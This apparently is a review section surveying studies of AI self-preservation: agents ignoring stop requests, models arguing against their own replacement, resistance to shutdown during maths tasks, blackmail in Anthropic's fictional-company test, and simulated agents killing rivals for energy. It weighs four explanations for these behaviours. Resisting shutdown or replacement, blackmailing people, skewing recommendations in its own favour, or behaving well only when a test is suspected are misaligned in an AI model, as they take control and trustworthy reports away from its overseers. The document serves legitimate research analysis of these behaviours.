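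Agents mostly gave reasons related to the message or the task. On the command-line tasks, the agent called the request suspicious in 39% of the disobedient responses and put the task first in 22%. One model, Kimi K3, treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't explain all of them. In 18.5% of the disobedient responses in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for delay, so some were probably mistakes.

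Biyani and colleagues do not list a wish to go on existing as a separate reason, though a few agents may have given it among the "other" reasons, and the reasons an agent writes may not be what caused its behavior. Agents disobeyed least often when the message said that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if they were carrying on for the sake of the task. The researchers acknowledge two large gaps in the experiment. It tests only goals that someone gave the agent in its instructions, and it can't detect an agent that would stop people from ever making the request.

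### Judging one's own replacement

A model's answer when asked whether it wants to survive is weak evidence, because training teaches models to deny it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead looked for inconsistency in models' recommendations. They gave 23 models invented test scores for an AI system already in use and for a replacement that was better on average by up to five percentage points. Each model had to choose between the two systems twice, once after being told it was the system in use and once after being told it was the replacement.

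A model that went by the scores would give the same recommendation whether it was the old system or the replacement. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system and installing the new one when it was the new one. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. When they were the old system, models brought up switching costs and operational risks that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed these concerns when they were the replacement. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close.

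"Self-preservation" may be too strong a name for this. A model cast as the replacement isn't running yet and has nothing to preserve, but it also argues for itself, which suggests that models favor whichever role they are given. However, when the models compared the systems as neutral judges, their verdicts agreed more with those they gave as the replacement than with those they gave as the old system, so the inconsistency came mainly from the role that faced removal.

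Telling one Qwen3 model that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system reduced its rate from 76.6% to 67.9%. Telling it to accept replacement reduced the rate to 32.1%. In a related model that reasons before it answers, the same instruction reduced the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

Migliarini and colleagues then used real model names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's stronger scores. Brand loyalty explains this better than a wish to survive, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been replaced either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low rate of resisting replacement may show deference more than good judgement.

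Another 2026 study, by Yujin Potter and colleagues, looked at models that act to preserve a different model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions this study and warns that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. Protecting another model is an even clearer case of behaviour that a survival instinct wouldn't explain.

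### Shutdown during a maths test

The experiments that started much of this discussion came from Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues there gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

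When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models' instructions simply didn't make clear which one took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

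| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning was about finishing the problems or not losing its work. In a third of the failures without advance instructions, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

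Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance in this test better than a survival drive does. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought the test too noisy to measure one. One reader objected that the models could well have realised that avoiding shutdown would help them, then decided that an explicit instruction mattered more. If so, the results would show that instructions can outweigh such reasoning, not that the reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied that staying on to finish the current task is different from generally seeking self-preservation, and that the results gave no evidence of general self-preservation. The reader saw little difference, since staying on is useful for so many tasks.

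Palisade mostly agreed with the reanalysis. In the discussion under Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, a member of the group wrote that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. He added that the strongest instruction hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. He also argued that it matters how hard researchers had to look for a behaviour, because anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes it. Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

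### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model had a harmless business goal at a fictional company and could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. In the best-known scenario, the model read in the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

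Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. Either alone could be enough to produce blackmail. Some models blackmailed the executive even when the replacement would have had the same goal, although removing the conflict reduced the rate for others. In the ten-day example, an agent whose only goal is to finish the work has no reason to resist a replacement with the same goal.

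These results call for caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario left a model no way to preserve its goal except harmful action, so the test may have measured problem-solving. Some models also argued from the company's interest rather than their own. In a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

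*Survive at All Costs* (2026) replaced a choice between two specific actions with a general choice between obeying ethics and the law and putting self-preservation first, and let the model work out what to do. Most models then took the risky option more often. But offering survival as one of two answers already suggests it to the model.

People easily read too much into such tests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses one in which a chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy at all costs and was being shut down, according to a company email, because the company no longer wanted this. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with Omohundro's argument about subgoals. But on that argument, the chatbot would try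 to survive in order to promote renewable energy, whereas most people don't want to survive just as a means to another goal.

### Agents that can run out of energy

Unlike the tests described so far, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) mostly gave the models no task. It placed them in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. It can collect energy from the grid, share it, kill another agent to take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

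In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4.1 never attacked either, so the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit its own figures very well. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials of each kind.

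Adding one sentence to tell the agents that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it faded when the danger was described as a game. But the agent's energy was a number in both versions, like a norn's hunger. It seems more likely that the added sentence changed the kind of story GPT-4o was continuing.

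In another test, models received instructions to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the way was safe, but in only 33.3% of trials when it had to cross poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial. The prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die, and a dead agent can't collect treasure, so turning back might have been better for the task as well as for survival. Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival that models absorb when they learn to predict text.

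### Four explanations compared

There are four proposed explanations for self-preserving behaviour in these experiments. A model may try to stay running because it needs to in order to complete its task. It may have misread what its instructions require. It may be imitating how people, or AI characters in stories, behave when threatened. Or it may have learned survival as a final goal. These explanations make different predictions, though those of the imitation explanation are rather vague.

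| Explanation | The task is finished | An authorised person clearly puts shutdown first | A replacement would do the task as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to a task | No resistance | Resistance, unless the model also cares about obeying | No resistance, if it only wants the task done |
| Misread instructions | No resistance | No resistance | Depends on what the instructions say |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the story the prompt suggests | Usually less resistance, as from an employee | Often resistance, as from an employee |
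| Final goal of survival | Resistance | Resistance, unless something outweighs or hides it | Resistance |

The evidence is clearest once a task is finished. All three models that Google DeepMind tested shut down every time after they had submitted their answers. LeCun said the same of a robot that has already brought the coffee. This result counts against a strong final goal of survival in those models, and both the task explanation and the misreading explanation predict it.

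Clear authorisation nearly always works too, which suggests that misreading explains much of the behaviour. But misreading can't explain an agent that finds a signature genuine and then writes that the task comes first. A drive to complete tasks fits these cases better, if instructions usually but not always override it.

Resistance to replacement is the hardest case to explain by the task alone. Some of Anthropic's models resisted a replacement with the same goal, and many of the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested argued against a better one. Imitation of human writing explains this fairly well, since employees have written a great deal about why they shouldn't be replaced. It also explains why one sentence about a game could change GPT-4o's behaviour so much, and why the agents in the simulated world fought when they had no task to protect. The weakness of this explanation is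 that it could fit almost any result, because one can find some human text to match.

A final goal of survival should show up more steadily across different tasks and wordings, and these experiments found no such pattern. However, a model with such a goal might comply when it suspected a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for both sets of benchmark tasks with the stop request included, and 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. Good behaviour in the developers' sessions is therefore somewhat better evidence than good behaviour on the benchmarks.

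Training can also give a model a general tendency to defend its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples of arguments against shutdown, on the grounds that it would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The models also argued for their continuation in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, most strongly when the training examples had given the reasons most explicitly in the first person. In one conversation, a judge scored the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

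Imitation and a learned final goal are compatible explanations, because a model could come to value its own survival by copying text about survival. Such a goal would still differ from a bacterium's. On the self-maintenance account, a bacterium has goals only because its activity keeps it alive, whereas this model would have learned to defend its own operation much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.
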